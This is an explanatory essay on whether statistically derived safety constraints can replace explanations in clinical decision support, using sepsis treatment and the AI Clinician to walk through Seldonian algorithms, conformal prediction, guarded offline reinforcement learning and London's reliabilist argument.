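# Clinician trust in decision-support systems with statistically derived safety constraints

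## The question, and the sepsis example

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. For example, a program might read a patient's chart and suggest a drug dose, which the doctor can order or ignore. Many such systems learn from large numbers of patient records, and some produce their advice in ways that neither the doctor nor the designer can follow. Designers can still add limits computed from data, such as a bound on how often the system will be wrong, or a rule that keeps it close to treatments doctors have used before. Doctors, statisticians, philosophers and regulators disagree about whether such limits can replace an explanation.

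Sepsis, an often deadly illness in which a patient's own reaction to an infection damages organs such as the kidneys and lungs, makes a good test case. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels), or both. Excess fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 2026). Randomised trials have not settled how to balance the two treatments. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues review the trials in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) and report no mortality benefit from giving less fluid rather than more after the initial resuscitation. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* is the protocol for ARISE FLUIDS, a trial designed to compare early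 vasopressors with a larger volume of fluid first.

Suppose a doctor in intensive care has a septic patient whose blood pressure is still low after two litres of fluid. She plans to give more, but the decision-support system recommends withholding more fluid and starting a low-dose vasopressor. She can't look up in a textbook which plan is right for this patient. Someone could tell her why the system chose the vasopressor, or how often recommendations like this one have turned out wrong.

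The doctor is invented, but real clinicians have asked for both. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study that showed clinicians an AI system's sepsis recommendations, one participant who was rapidly losing faith in the tool asked, "So why in the world is the AI asking me to start pressors?" Several others expected their overall trust to depend on evidence about the tool's effect on patients, which they wanted to see before using it.

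An explanation gives the clinician different information from an error rate. The explanation concerns the recommendation on the screen. If she learns that a high lactate reading drove it, and she knows that the laboratory spoiled that sample, she has a reason to set the advice aside. An error rate concerns a whole class of recommendations, so a rate of 5% gives her no way to tell whether tonight's advice belongs to the 5%. But a sensible explanation of one recommendation is no evidence about how often equally sensible explanations have accompanied bad advice.

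*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "intuitive trust", which depends on whether a decision makes sense to an expert, and "formal trust", which depends on whether the process that led to it meets an established standard. Formal trust in this sense is related to statistical trust but differs from it, because a process can meet every standard and still have a high error rate.

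### Terms

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs produce its output. One example is a risk score that adds one point for each abnormal vital sign, because a nurse can redo the sum. A black box is a model that people cannot follow in this way, such as a neural network that uses millions of adjustable numbers to label a chest X-ray "pneumonia".

A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a second method produces afterwards. For instance, after the network flags pneumonia, another program might shade part of the image to show what most influenced the result. The shading may look right to a radiologist and still misdescribe what the network did. Zhao (2026) cautions in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a plausible explanation is not necessarily faithful, and that its plausibility is not evidence that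 it is.

A statistically derived safety constraint is a limit on a system's outputs that designers compute from data and that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the medical example of a program that names a set of two possible diseases, B and D, rather than one, at a 95% confidence level. The paper describes this as a 95% probability that the disease is B or D. That is true over a long run of patients, where about 95 of every 100 such sets contain the right answer, but it does not necessarily hold for each individual patient.

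Statistical robustness, the broader assurance a hospital would want, is evidence that a system's error or harm rate stays within a stated limit across the patients and settings where clinicians use it. For a sepsis tool, this would mean evidence that its error rate stays under the limit in a rural hospital as well as in the teaching hospital that supplied its data.

Trust is a clinician's willingness to act on something she cannot fully check for herself, as when she starts an antibiotic on the strength of a laboratory report. Appropriate reliance is the behavior of following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe a case that tests it. Electronic records miss some of the fluid that a patient loses or keeps, so a system might recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient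 already has too much. A doctor who relies on the system appropriately would refuse that advice and still accept its sound vasopressor dose four hours later. A clinician can trust a system highly and still rely on it badly, most obviously through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little checking.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind for sepsis is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They tested it only on past records, and according to Sivaraman and colleagues, no sepsis treatment recommender has entered practice. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) have since applied a later version of the approach to steroid doses, also using past records, in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in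 patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*. The 2018 design is simple enough to explain step by step.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each situation (in medicine, a treatment to each patient state). Usually the program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its policy. This is harmless in chess, but a program that experimented with vasopressors would kill people. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses records of what doctors saw, what they gave and what happened to the patient to estimate which treatments lead to better outcomes.

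However, the records contain only the outcomes of what doctors chose to do. In situations where they rarely tried a treatment, the program has almost no data to learn from, and Zhao warns that a learned policy may recommend rare actions in exactly those situations. Doctors also choose treatments for reasons they don't record. If they give vasopressors to patients who look sicker than their measurements indicate, the drugs will seem more dangerous than they are. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the method assumes there are no such hidden influences, which they say is rarely true.

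To build the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues started from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston and used 80% of them for training. They described each patient with 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and treatments already received, and divided the record into four-hour steps covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They then used a clustering method to sort the steps into 750 groups with similar values. Each group is a patient state, and a patient is in exactly one state at any moment.

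The designers grouped treatments just as coarsely, dividing fluid volume and vasopressor dose into five levels each, including zero, which makes 25 possible combinations. For every state and combination, they counted how often patients moved to each possible next state. If doctors had given a certain combination 40 times in one state, and ten of those patients had moved to a particular worse state, the estimated chance of that move would be one in four. At the end of each patient's record, the program received a reward of +100 if the patient survived and -100 if the patient died.

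From these counts the program works out the value of each treatment a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

T is the estimated chance of moving to state s′, R is the reward for arriving there, and V is the value of being there if the policy keeps choosing the treatments. The sum runs over all possible next states. The factor γ, set at 0.99, shrinks later rewards, so survival 18 steps (72 hours) away counts for about 83 points instead of 100. The program starts with a random policy, computes the values, and switches each state to its highest-valued treatment. It repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

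The resulting policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In a second dataset of 79,073 American admissions, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have been on them 30% of the time under the policy. Doctors' doses were very close to the recommended ones 58% of the time for vasopressors and about 36% of the time for fluids. A doctor using the system would therefore have faced disagreements like the one described above on most shifts. The designers estimated that their policy would do better than the doctors', but outside critics dispute this.

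### The frequent-action rule

The simplest safeguard in the AI Clinician restricts what it can recommend. The designers limited its choices to actions that doctors had taken fairly often, and they excluded any transition (a move from one state to another after a given treatment) that appeared fewer than five times in the records. The program picks the treatment with the highest value from those that remain, so it cannot recommend a dose combination that no doctor in Boston had tried on such patients.

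*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), reports that over two thirds of the time the system recommends an action that doctors took at least 5% of the time in the training data. This figure is a count of states, 513 out of 750. Some states hold many more patients than others, so it does not give the share of patients or of recommendations. In the other 237 states, doctors chose the recommended treatment less than 5% of the time.

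The 5% mark is also low. Doctors choosing at random among the 25 combinations would pick each one 4% of the time. The floor of five observations is lower still. With about 13,700 patients in training and around 14 steps for each, an average state holds roughly 260 recorded decisions, and five is about 2% of those. The rule usefully excludes treatments that doctors almost never gave, but it leaves plenty of room for treatments that most of them would find unusual. The designers intended this, arguing that an algorithm may point towards treatment patterns that are new or infrequent.

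The rule meets only half of the definition of a statistically derived safety constraint given above. Its boundary comes from data, but it has no associated probability of harm or error. It also depends entirely on how the designers defined the states. The waterlogged patient in Habli and colleagues' example might share a state with many patients who needed fluid, and the rule would then allow "give fluid" as a common action for that state. Later designers have made the idea stricter. One of the prototypes that Sivaraman and colleagues built finds the 100 most similar past patients and withholds any recommendation for a plan that fewer than ten of them received.

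It is not obvious whether the AI Clinician counts as a black box. The finished policy is a table with 750 rows, and anyone can read off the treatment for a given row. But the doctor cannot readily see why her patient was placed in that row, which depends on distances across dozens of variables at once, or why the treatment scored well, which depends on long chains of estimated moves through other states. The 2018 paper describes the system's decisions as "clinically interpretable", citing a second model that ranked the variables most useful for predicting whether a drug would be given. That ranking is a post hoc explanation of the policy as a whole. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues accept that it does not provide interpretability for an individual patient, which is what the doctor was asking for. They add that the system was far from ready to direct treatment.

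### Where the positions part

One position is that the doctor is justified in acting on a tool's advice if the tool has shown a low enough rate of error or harm among patients like hers, even though nobody can explain how it reached that advice. This position is rooted in reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that reliably yields truth, whether or not anyone can explain the process. The opposing position is that someone must be able to inspect the reasoning behind a decision about a particular patient, however good the tool's record. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* takes a middle view. It treats explanation and validation as compatible because they meet different requirements, and its design is meant to provide both.

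Much of the disagreement is over questions that evidence could help answer. One is how much a guarantee established over thousands of patients tells a clinician about an individual patient. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians and regulators can misread a mathematically valid guarantee if nobody explains what it means in practice. Another question is whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice or only make all advice more persuasive.

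Designers commonly present the doctor as the final check on the system. Habli and colleagues see a dilemma in this, because the system adds little if she works out her own plan every time, and she is accepting its advice blindly if she does not. Regulators cannot wait for philosophers to settle the debate before deciding what a manufacturer must explain and what a human overseer must be able to do.

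## How safety constraints are derived from data

Unlike the AI Clinician's frequent-action rule, several methods give a probability of failure, but they define failure differently. It may mean that a policy does too much harm on average, that a list of diagnoses omits the right one, that a patient's condition moves outside the range covered by the records, or that a person would have done better without the treatment. A clinician told only that a tool is "95% safe" cannot know which kind of failure the figure refers to.

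### Testing a policy before release

Most machine-learning algorithms search for the solution that scores best on an objective such as accuracy or survival. A designer can penalize an unwanted side effect, but she has to guess how large the penalty should be, and an algorithm that learns from limited data may still settle on a harmful solution. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), proposed that users instead state what they regard as undesirable and how much risk of it they will accept. The algorithm must then keep the risk within that limit or return no solution. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon.

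The requirement is:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is what the algorithm produces from the data, such as a policy for dosing insulin. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and a value above zero means there is too much of it. If the user will accept hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) in up to 5% of cases, then g is the policy's hypoglycaemia rate minus 5%. The number δ is the chance of failure the user will accept, such as 0.05.

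The probability in the formula describes how the algorithm performs across possible data sets, not whether a particular policy is safe. A given policy either causes hypoglycaemia in more than 5% of cases or it doesn't, but a hospital that had collected its records in a different year would have ended up with a different policy. Thomas and colleagues explain the formula by imagining many such data sets. If someone ran the algorithm on each of them, at most about 5% of the resulting policies would break the limit. The method can't reduce that share to zero. In an earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), the group wrote that it is generally impossible to guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur.

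A simple Seldonian algorithm divides the data into two parts. It uses one part, the candidate data, to find a policy that performs well and looks likely to meet the limit. It then uses the other part, the safety data, to calculate how bad that policy could plausibly be. If even this pessimistic figure is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

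The division matters because a search through thousands of policies will turn up some that look safe by luck, and that luck does not carry over to data not used in the search. According to UMass' tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, the guarantee holds however the designer picks the candidate, provided that she doesn't use the safety data. The candidate stage also tends to overestimate a policy's chance of passing the safety test, especially when good performance and safety conflict. To correct for this, the tutorial doubles the margin of error at that stage, which it describes as a hack.

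Suppose an algorithm has chosen an insulin policy, and the safety data show hypoglycaemia in 3% of cases. The limit is 5%. Whether 3% is low enough depends on the number of cases, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives an upper bound on the true rate:

upper bound = observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of independent cases in the safety data, and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0 when δ is 0.05. With 1,000 cases, the square root is 3.9 percentage points and the upper bound is 6.9%, which is above the limit, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found. With 10,000 cases and the same policy and observed rate, the square root falls to 1.2 points and the bound to 4.2%, so the policy passes. It would take about 3,750 cases to bring the bound down to 5%.

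Hoeffding's inequality works for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum, whatever its distribution, but it gives a wide margin. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that relies on it may need an impractical amount of data, so they also allow approximate methods such as Student's t-test, which assumes that the average of the results follows a bell curve. They call an algorithm that uses such a method "quasi-Seldonian" because its assumptions are reasonable but false.

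In the insulin example, the t-test approximates the upper bound well with 1,000 cases but not with 200. With 1,000 cases, it gives 3.9%, close to the 4.0% from an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, and the policy passes easily. With 200 cases, only six of them involving hypoglycaemia, the t-test would still pass the policy, but the exact upper bound is nearly 6%, so the policy should have failed. Serious harms are usually rare, so a hospital could easily have six events rather than 30.

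No patient has been treated under the new policy, so the 3% has to come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records of patients treated under a different one. A common technique is importance sampling. If doctors gave a certain dose on 10% of days and the new policy would give it on 30%, each of those days counts three times. The weighting corrects the average but makes it less stable, because a few heavily weighted days can determine the result. If some days count three times, Hoeffding's margin is three times as wide. Even with 10,000 cases, the upper bound in the example would be 6.7%, and the policy would fail after all.

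Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets two numbers in a bolus calculator, the formula that tells a patient how much insulin to inject before a meal. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, a later tutorial on the same problem, gives the formula:

injection = carbohydrate / CR + (blood glucose − target) / CF

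CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is how far one unit lowers blood glucose. With a CR of 10 and a CF of 20, a patient about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, whose glucose is 60 above target, injects 6 + 3 = 9 units. The algorithm looks for a better CR and CF for each patient, but low blood sugar must not become more prevalent than it was under the patient's original settings. This limit is relative, unlike the fixed 5% above.

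Over 200 trials, an ordinary algorithm often proposed settings that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. This is good evidence that an explicit limit can prevent harmful changes that a penalty allows. The evidence is weak for real patients, because the trials used simulated patients and a quasi-Seldonian algorithm. The later tutorial is even further from practice. It uses 2,500 simulated days of data, almost seven years, from one of thirty virtual patients, picked for having less volatile blood sugar than the others.

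An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would satisfy any limit, so meeting the limit does not show that a tool is useful. Returning no solution is also harmless only if there is something to fall back on. The patient with diabetes can keep her current settings. In sepsis, the doctor has to act within the next four hours and would fall back on her own plan. Returning no solution is therefore acceptable for a decision-support system, but not for a machine that gives the drugs itself. The method also covers only the harms that the user defines. A sepsis policy that passed a test for dangerous heart rhythms might still cause fluid to build up in patients' lungs.

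### Sets that contain the right answer

Conformal prediction, which produced the set of diseases B and D in the introductory example, constrains answers rather than policies. Designers choose in advance how often the set should contain the true answer, a share called the coverage. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, can be added to any model that scores each possible answer, including a black box.

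Suppose a model estimates whether a septic patient's infection began in the lungs, urinary tract, abdomen or skin. It gives each source a probability, but nobody has checked whether these probabilities are accurate. The designers therefore keep back a calibration set of labelled cases that the model did not see in training, in this example 99 patients whose source of infection doctors later confirmed.

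For each of the 99, the designers calculate a score that measures how badly the model did. A simple score is one minus the probability the model gave to the true source of the infection. If the infection was in the lungs and the model gave the lungs 80%, the score is 0.2. If it gave them 10%, the score is 0.9.

They then sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick a threshold, q. If n is the number of calibration cases and α is the share of misses they will tolerate, q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and an α of 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score.

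When a new patient arrives, the program works out what the score would be if each source in turn were the true one, and it lists every source that scores no worse than the threshold:

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}

If q is 0.75, the set includes every source to which the model assigns a probability of at least 25%. For a patient with probabilities of 55% for the lungs, 30% for the urinary tract, 10% for the abdomen and 5% for the skin, the set contains the lungs and the urinary tract. For a patient with 92% for the lungs, it contains only the lungs.

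The guarantee is that the true answer, Y, will be in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

This can be proved by ranking the new patient and the 99 calibration patients together by score. If the new patient comes from the same source as the others, she is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so she has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If she is among them, her true answer scores no higher than the threshold and is therefore in the set.

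This argument holds however good or bad the model is. A poor model gives low probabilities to true answers, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. If q were 0.97, the set would include every source with a probability of at least 3%, so the set for the patient above would contain all four sources. Coverage would still be at least 90%, but her doctor would learn nothing from the set.

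The argument assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning that their data would be equally likely in any order. Distribution shift, a difference between the patients a system was built on and those it is now used on, breaks this assumption. For instance, a hospital that starts to admit more transplant patients can no longer count on the 90% figure. That figure is also an average over all patients and all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn, so it may be lower for a subgroup or for an unusual small calibration set.

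Sepsis treatment poses a harder problem because there is no true answer to calibrate against. Doctors can eventually confirm where an infection began, but not which dose of vasopressor was right, because the records contain only the dose the doctor gave. *SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a system that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses, therefore limits false discoveries, so that on average no more than a chosen share of the recommendations it issues have an uncertainty score at or above a cutoff. The score measures how far two versions of the model disagree, so a "false discovery" is a recommendation with high uncertainty, not necessarily a treatment that harmed someone.

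### Keeping patients within the records

The frequent-action rule restricts treatments one state at a time, so a policy can obey it at every step and still bring a patient to a state unlike any in the records. For example, a policy might give a little less fluid than usual at each of six consecutive steps. Each dose is common enough for the patient's state at the time, but after 24 hours she may have had so little fluid in total that nobody in the records resembles her. The program's estimates of what will happen next are then little better than guesses.

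*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to prevent this drift. The method describes a patient by 13 changing measurements and lets the program choose any amount of fluid and any dose of vasopressor, whereas the AI Clinician had 750 states and 25 dose combinations. The reward at each four-hour step is one divided by the patient's SOFA score, which rises as more organs fail. A score of 2 gives a reward of 0.5, and a score of 10 gives 0.1.

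The mathematical framework is a constrained Markov decision process. To the states, treatments, transitions and rewards of the AI Clinician, it adds costs that the policy must keep under a ceiling. The program looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

maximise V_r(π), subject to V_g(π) ≤ c_g and V_j(π) ≤ c_j for every j

V_r is the policy's expected total reward. V_g is the expected cost of leaving the region the data cover, and each V_j is the expected cost of breaching a physiological limit. The c's are the ceilings on these costs. Later steps count slightly less than earlier ones.

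The constraint on V_g depends on a classifier called a guardian. The designers build it by finding the smallest region, by volume, that excludes no more than a chosen share of the recorded pairs of patient state and treatment. Pairs inside the region receive a penalty of 0, and pairs outside it receive a penalty of 1. For example, suppose the limit on V_g is 0.05 and each step counts for 99% of the one before. There are 18 steps in 72 hours, and leaving the region at the last step would still add 0.84 to the total penalty. Under a policy that meets the limit, the chance that a patient leaves the region at any point in the 72 hours is therefore no more than 0.05 / 0.84, or about 6%.

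The physiological constraints are simpler. Oxygen saturation should stay at or above 92%, and urine output at or above 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour (35 millilitres per hour for a 70-kilogram person). These thresholds come from clinical guidelines, and the data are used only to estimate how often a policy would breach them. Because the ceiling applies to the expected total, a policy can breach them occasionally.

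Yan and colleagues need both kinds of constraint because each covers cases the other misses. If doctors often give a harmful treatment, it lies well inside the region. The guardian could therefore allow more fluid for a patient who already has too much, just as the frequent-action rule could. A limit on oxygen saturation makes the program less likely to give more fluid, provided that its model predicts the fall in oxygen.

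But that prediction is only as good as the data behind it. For a dose of vasopressor that no doctor has tried, the model might forecast excellent oxygen levels and healthy urine output, and the physiological constraints would allow it. The guardian rules the dose out because there is no evidence that it helps or harms. In the designers' tests, a version with the physiological constraints but no guardian had almost no agreement with clinicians' decisions.

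They also prove that a policy that meets slightly tightened ceilings in the estimated model will meet the original ceilings for real patients with a probability of at least 1 − 2β − 4δ. Here β is the chance of leaving the region within the period considered, and δ is an allowance for errors in the estimates. If both are set at 0.05, the guaranteed probability is only 70%.

How much the ceilings must tighten depends on how accurately the program has learned the chances of moving between states, and this is where the theorem looks weakest in practice. The method behind the theorem estimates those chances by averaging over similar cases, and a parameter called the bandwidth sets how similar they must be. Each move involves 13 measurements before, 13 after and two doses, or 28 quantities. Under the theorem's formula, halving the bandwidth without increasing the sampling error would take 2²⁸ (about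 268 million) times as many records. The data set had 18,923 intensive care stays. The theorem shows that the error disappears as the amount of data grows without limit, but it can't certify a policy learned from a data set of this size.

The published condition on the guardian's sample size also seems doubtful. At a confidence level of 95% and with a gap of 0.01 between the two tolerances in the formula, 13 records would satisfy it, but 13 records seem too few to outline a region in 15 dimensions. The proofs also concern a guardian built from polynomials, while the experiments used a different classifier that was easier to run. The design is a sensible answer to a real problem, but its statistical guarantee is much less secure than that of split conformal prediction, which follows from a short argument about ranks.

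### Patients who would have done better untreated

A treatment that helps on average can still hurt many of the people who receive it. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of an intervention that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A policy that maximises the average outcome would treat everyone. Their method limits the harm rate, which is the probability that a policy treats a patient who would have done better untreated:

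P(Y(1) < Y(0) and π(X) = 1) ≤ α

Y(1) is the outcome if the patient receives the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome if she does not. An outcome of 1 means recovery and 0 means no recovery. π(X) = 1 means that the policy assigns treatment to a patient with characteristics X.

The difficulty is that nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person. Suppose that a large randomised trial finds that 60% of patients recover with the treatment and 50% recover without it. At least two very different populations would produce exactly this result:

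| Of every 100 patients | If harm is as low as possible | If harm is as high as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50 | 10 |
| Recover only if treated | 10 | 50 |
| Recover only if untreated | 0 | 40 |
| Do not recover either way | 40 | 0 |

In both columns, 60 of 100 patients recover if treated and 50 recover if untreated. The treatment harms nobody in the first column and 40 patients in the second. Enrolling more patients would not help distinguish the two cases, because each patient is either treated or untreated, so the trial observes only one of the two outcomes. The trial can only give a range for the proportion of patients harmed. The upper end of that range is min{1 − μ₁, μ₀}, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the recovery rates with and without treatment. Here it is 40%, the smaller of 40% and 50%.

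The range of possible harm rates is narrower for some kinds of patients than for others. If 95% of young patients recover with the treatment, it can harm at most 5% of them. A policy can therefore limit the harm rate by restricting treatment to certain kinds of patients, even though no one can identify any individual the treatment harmed.

Jin and Egami make this choice using proxy labels. They label a trial patient as possibly harmed by treatment if she received it and did not recover, since she might have recovered without it. They also label an untreated patient who recovered, since the treatment might have prevented her recovery. Many labeled patients were never at risk of harm from the treatment. For example, a treated patient who died might have died anyway. But the labels include everyone the treatment would harm, because such a patient fails to recover if treated and recovers if untreated,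 so the number of labeled patients can overstate harm but never understate it.

The next step is to ask whether a new patient stands out from the suspects. A model scores every patient on how promising the treatment looks for her, weighing the expected benefit against the greatest possible harm. The program then calculates a p-value:

p = (1 + number of suspects who look at least as promising as the new patient) / (1 + number of calibration patients)

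The system recommends treatment only if p is at most α. With 199 calibration patients and an α of 0.05, this means that no more than nine of them can count toward p. If seven do, p is 8/200, or 4%, and the system recommends treatment, but if 15 do, p is 16/200, or 8%, and it doesn't.

This works for a reason similar to the argument about ranks in split conformal prediction. Suppose we add the new patient to the 199 others and rank everyone in the group whom the treatment would harm from most to least promising. The program treats the new patient only if at most nine suspects looked at least as promising as she did. Every harmed patient is a suspect, so if she would be harmed and is still treated, she must rank in the top ten. At most ten of the 200 patients can rank that high. If she is equally likely to be any of the 200, the chance that she is both harmed and treated is at most 5%.

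Because the proxies overstate harm, the method would often withhold a safe treatment. The designers make this less frequent by choosing which arm of the trial to calibrate with. In the example above, 40% of treated patients are suspects because they did not recover, and 50% of untreated patients are suspects because they did. The treated arm's count matches the worst case exactly, so that arm is the better choice. For other kinds of patient, the untreated arm may be better. A model chooses the arm for each kind of patient. If the model is wrong, the policy treats fewer people than it could, but the harm rate stays under the limit.

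With data from a randomised trial, the method doesn't assume that any model is accurate. It does assume that new patients come from the same population as the trial, that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, and that the outcome has only two values. With ordinary hospital records, the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if the designers have a good model of either how doctors chose whom to treat or how patients fared. It also requires that doctors had no unrecorded reasons for their choices, which Nguyen and colleagues say is rarely true. In a simulation where both models were wrong, the harm rate moderately exceeded the limit.

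The only test on real people used a non-medical treatment, a conversation with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. Success meant a belief score below 50 afterwards. Treating all 667 people in the test group gave an estimated worst-case harm rate of 3.9%, above the chosen limit of 2.5%. The method selected 605 of them, with an estimated rate of 2.5%, and the estimated success rate fell only slightly, from 27% to 25%. The proof supports the guarantee better than this experiment does, because the harm estimate had a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The result is consistent with the guarantee but can't confirm it.

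The limit applies to everyone the policy considers, including those it leaves untreated. If a policy treats 10% of patients and has a harm rate of 5%, it may be harming half of the people it treats. Jin and Egami note that treating a random 5% of patients would satisfy the limit, which would protect people only by leaving most of them untreated.

### Comparing the limits

| Method | What it limits | What it relies on |
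|---|---|---|
| Seldonian algorithm | The chance of releasing a policy that does too much of a defined harm on average | Safety data that played no part in the search, and a sound estimate of what the new policy would do |
| Split conformal prediction | The share of cases in which the set misses the true answer | Labelled cases that are exchangeable with new ones |
| Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning | Departure from recorded states and treatments, and expected breaches of physiological limits | An accurate model of how patients change within the region |
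| Conformal policy learning | The share of patients whom the policy treats to their detriment | A randomised trial, or records that include doctors' reasons for treating |

A policy can respect one of these limits and break another. Suppose a new insulin policy reduces hypoglycaemia from 5% of patients to 4%. It passes a Seldonian test that forbids any increase, but the 4% might all be people who would have been fine under the old policy. Because the trial data can't rule this out, conformal policy learning with a limit of 2% would not allow the new policy for everyone. If past practice was bad, a policy could also stay close to it and do badly on every other measure.

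For the doctor whose system recommends a vasopressor instead of more fluid, a conformal set would help mainly with the diagnosis. A Seldonian test would show that patients treated by the system's policy probably suffer no more of a listed harm, on average, than the hospital has agreed to accept. The guardian would show that doctors have given similar doses to similar patients. The harm rate comes closest to telling her whether the drug will leave this patient worse off, but it is the hardest to apply to sepsis because it covers a single decision to treat or not, and she adjusts two treatments every few hours. Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning handles repeated doses of both, but its guardian measures resemblance to past cases, and some of those patients did not do well.

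## The case for accepting proven reliability without an explanation

All of these limits describe how a system performs, but they don't give the doctor a reason for its recommendation. Some philosophers think she doesn't need one if tests have shown the system to be reliable. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They trace the view that reliability is enough to an argument the philosopher Alex John London published in 2019. The opposing camp follows Luciano Floridi, who proposed explainability as a fifth principle of medical ethics alongside autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice.

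### London's argument

London begins with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will carry its load because engineers have detailed mathematical models of materials and stresses. If doctors had equally good models of disease, it would be fair to expect the same kind of explanation from them and their software. His first premise is that medicine lacks such models and its knowledge of causes is incomplete. Doctors often don't know how a disease does its damage or how a drug relieves it.

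Treatments also tend to work long before anyone can explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases the evidence that patients improved justified the prescription.

Plausible explanations have a much worse record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. A theory about how drugs act led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow, and trials refuted it too. London thinks confidence in such theories made the treatments harder to test. He adds that roughly nine out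 of ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although each presumably had a rationale.

London concludes that tested accuracy should matter more than explanation where causal knowledge is lacking. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients with sepsis each year. A simple score detects 800 of them, and a black-box model with the same number of false alarms detects 860. If the hospital chooses the score because its staff can understand it, it will miss 60 more patients a year. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for such losses.

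London doubts that doctors can explain their own decisions well enough for a black box to lower the existing standard. A doctor who suspects that a trial's results won't hold for a frail 85-year-old with kidney disease is using associations she has built up over years, and she may be unable to say which of them mattered. She can offer a reason afterwards, but several reasons might fit the same decision. Much clinical judgement does work this way, but medicine has second opinions and case reviews to catch bad judgement, and these work partly by asking doctors for their reasons.

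London would permit unexplained systems only under demanding requirements. Regulators should restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable, much as they specify which conditions a drug may treat. Developers should test it on several data sets to find where its accuracy breaks down. Before hospitals adopt it, prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of treatment, should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Audits should continue after adoption because clinical practice changes.

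The AI Clinician does not meet these conditions, since its designers tested it only on past records. Its recommendations are also causal claims, which London treats with particular caution. A recommendation to start a vasopressor is a claim about what will happen if the doctor acts, and accurate prediction is not enough to support it, because a model can predict well from patterns that have nothing to do with causes. London mentions a model that associated the entry "cocaine test: negative" with a higher chance of readmission to hospital. The pattern may help to identify patients who will return, but it doesn't show the hospital how to prevent readmission. He draws a similar lesson from a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk, concluding that a model should be used only for questions its data can support.

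Someone who accepts London's ranking can still want explanations for research. According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* (2023), Pierce and colleagues think that accuracy is sufficient for decisions about current patients, and that the best reason to seek causal explanations is to improve the care of future ones.

### Explanations of black boxes

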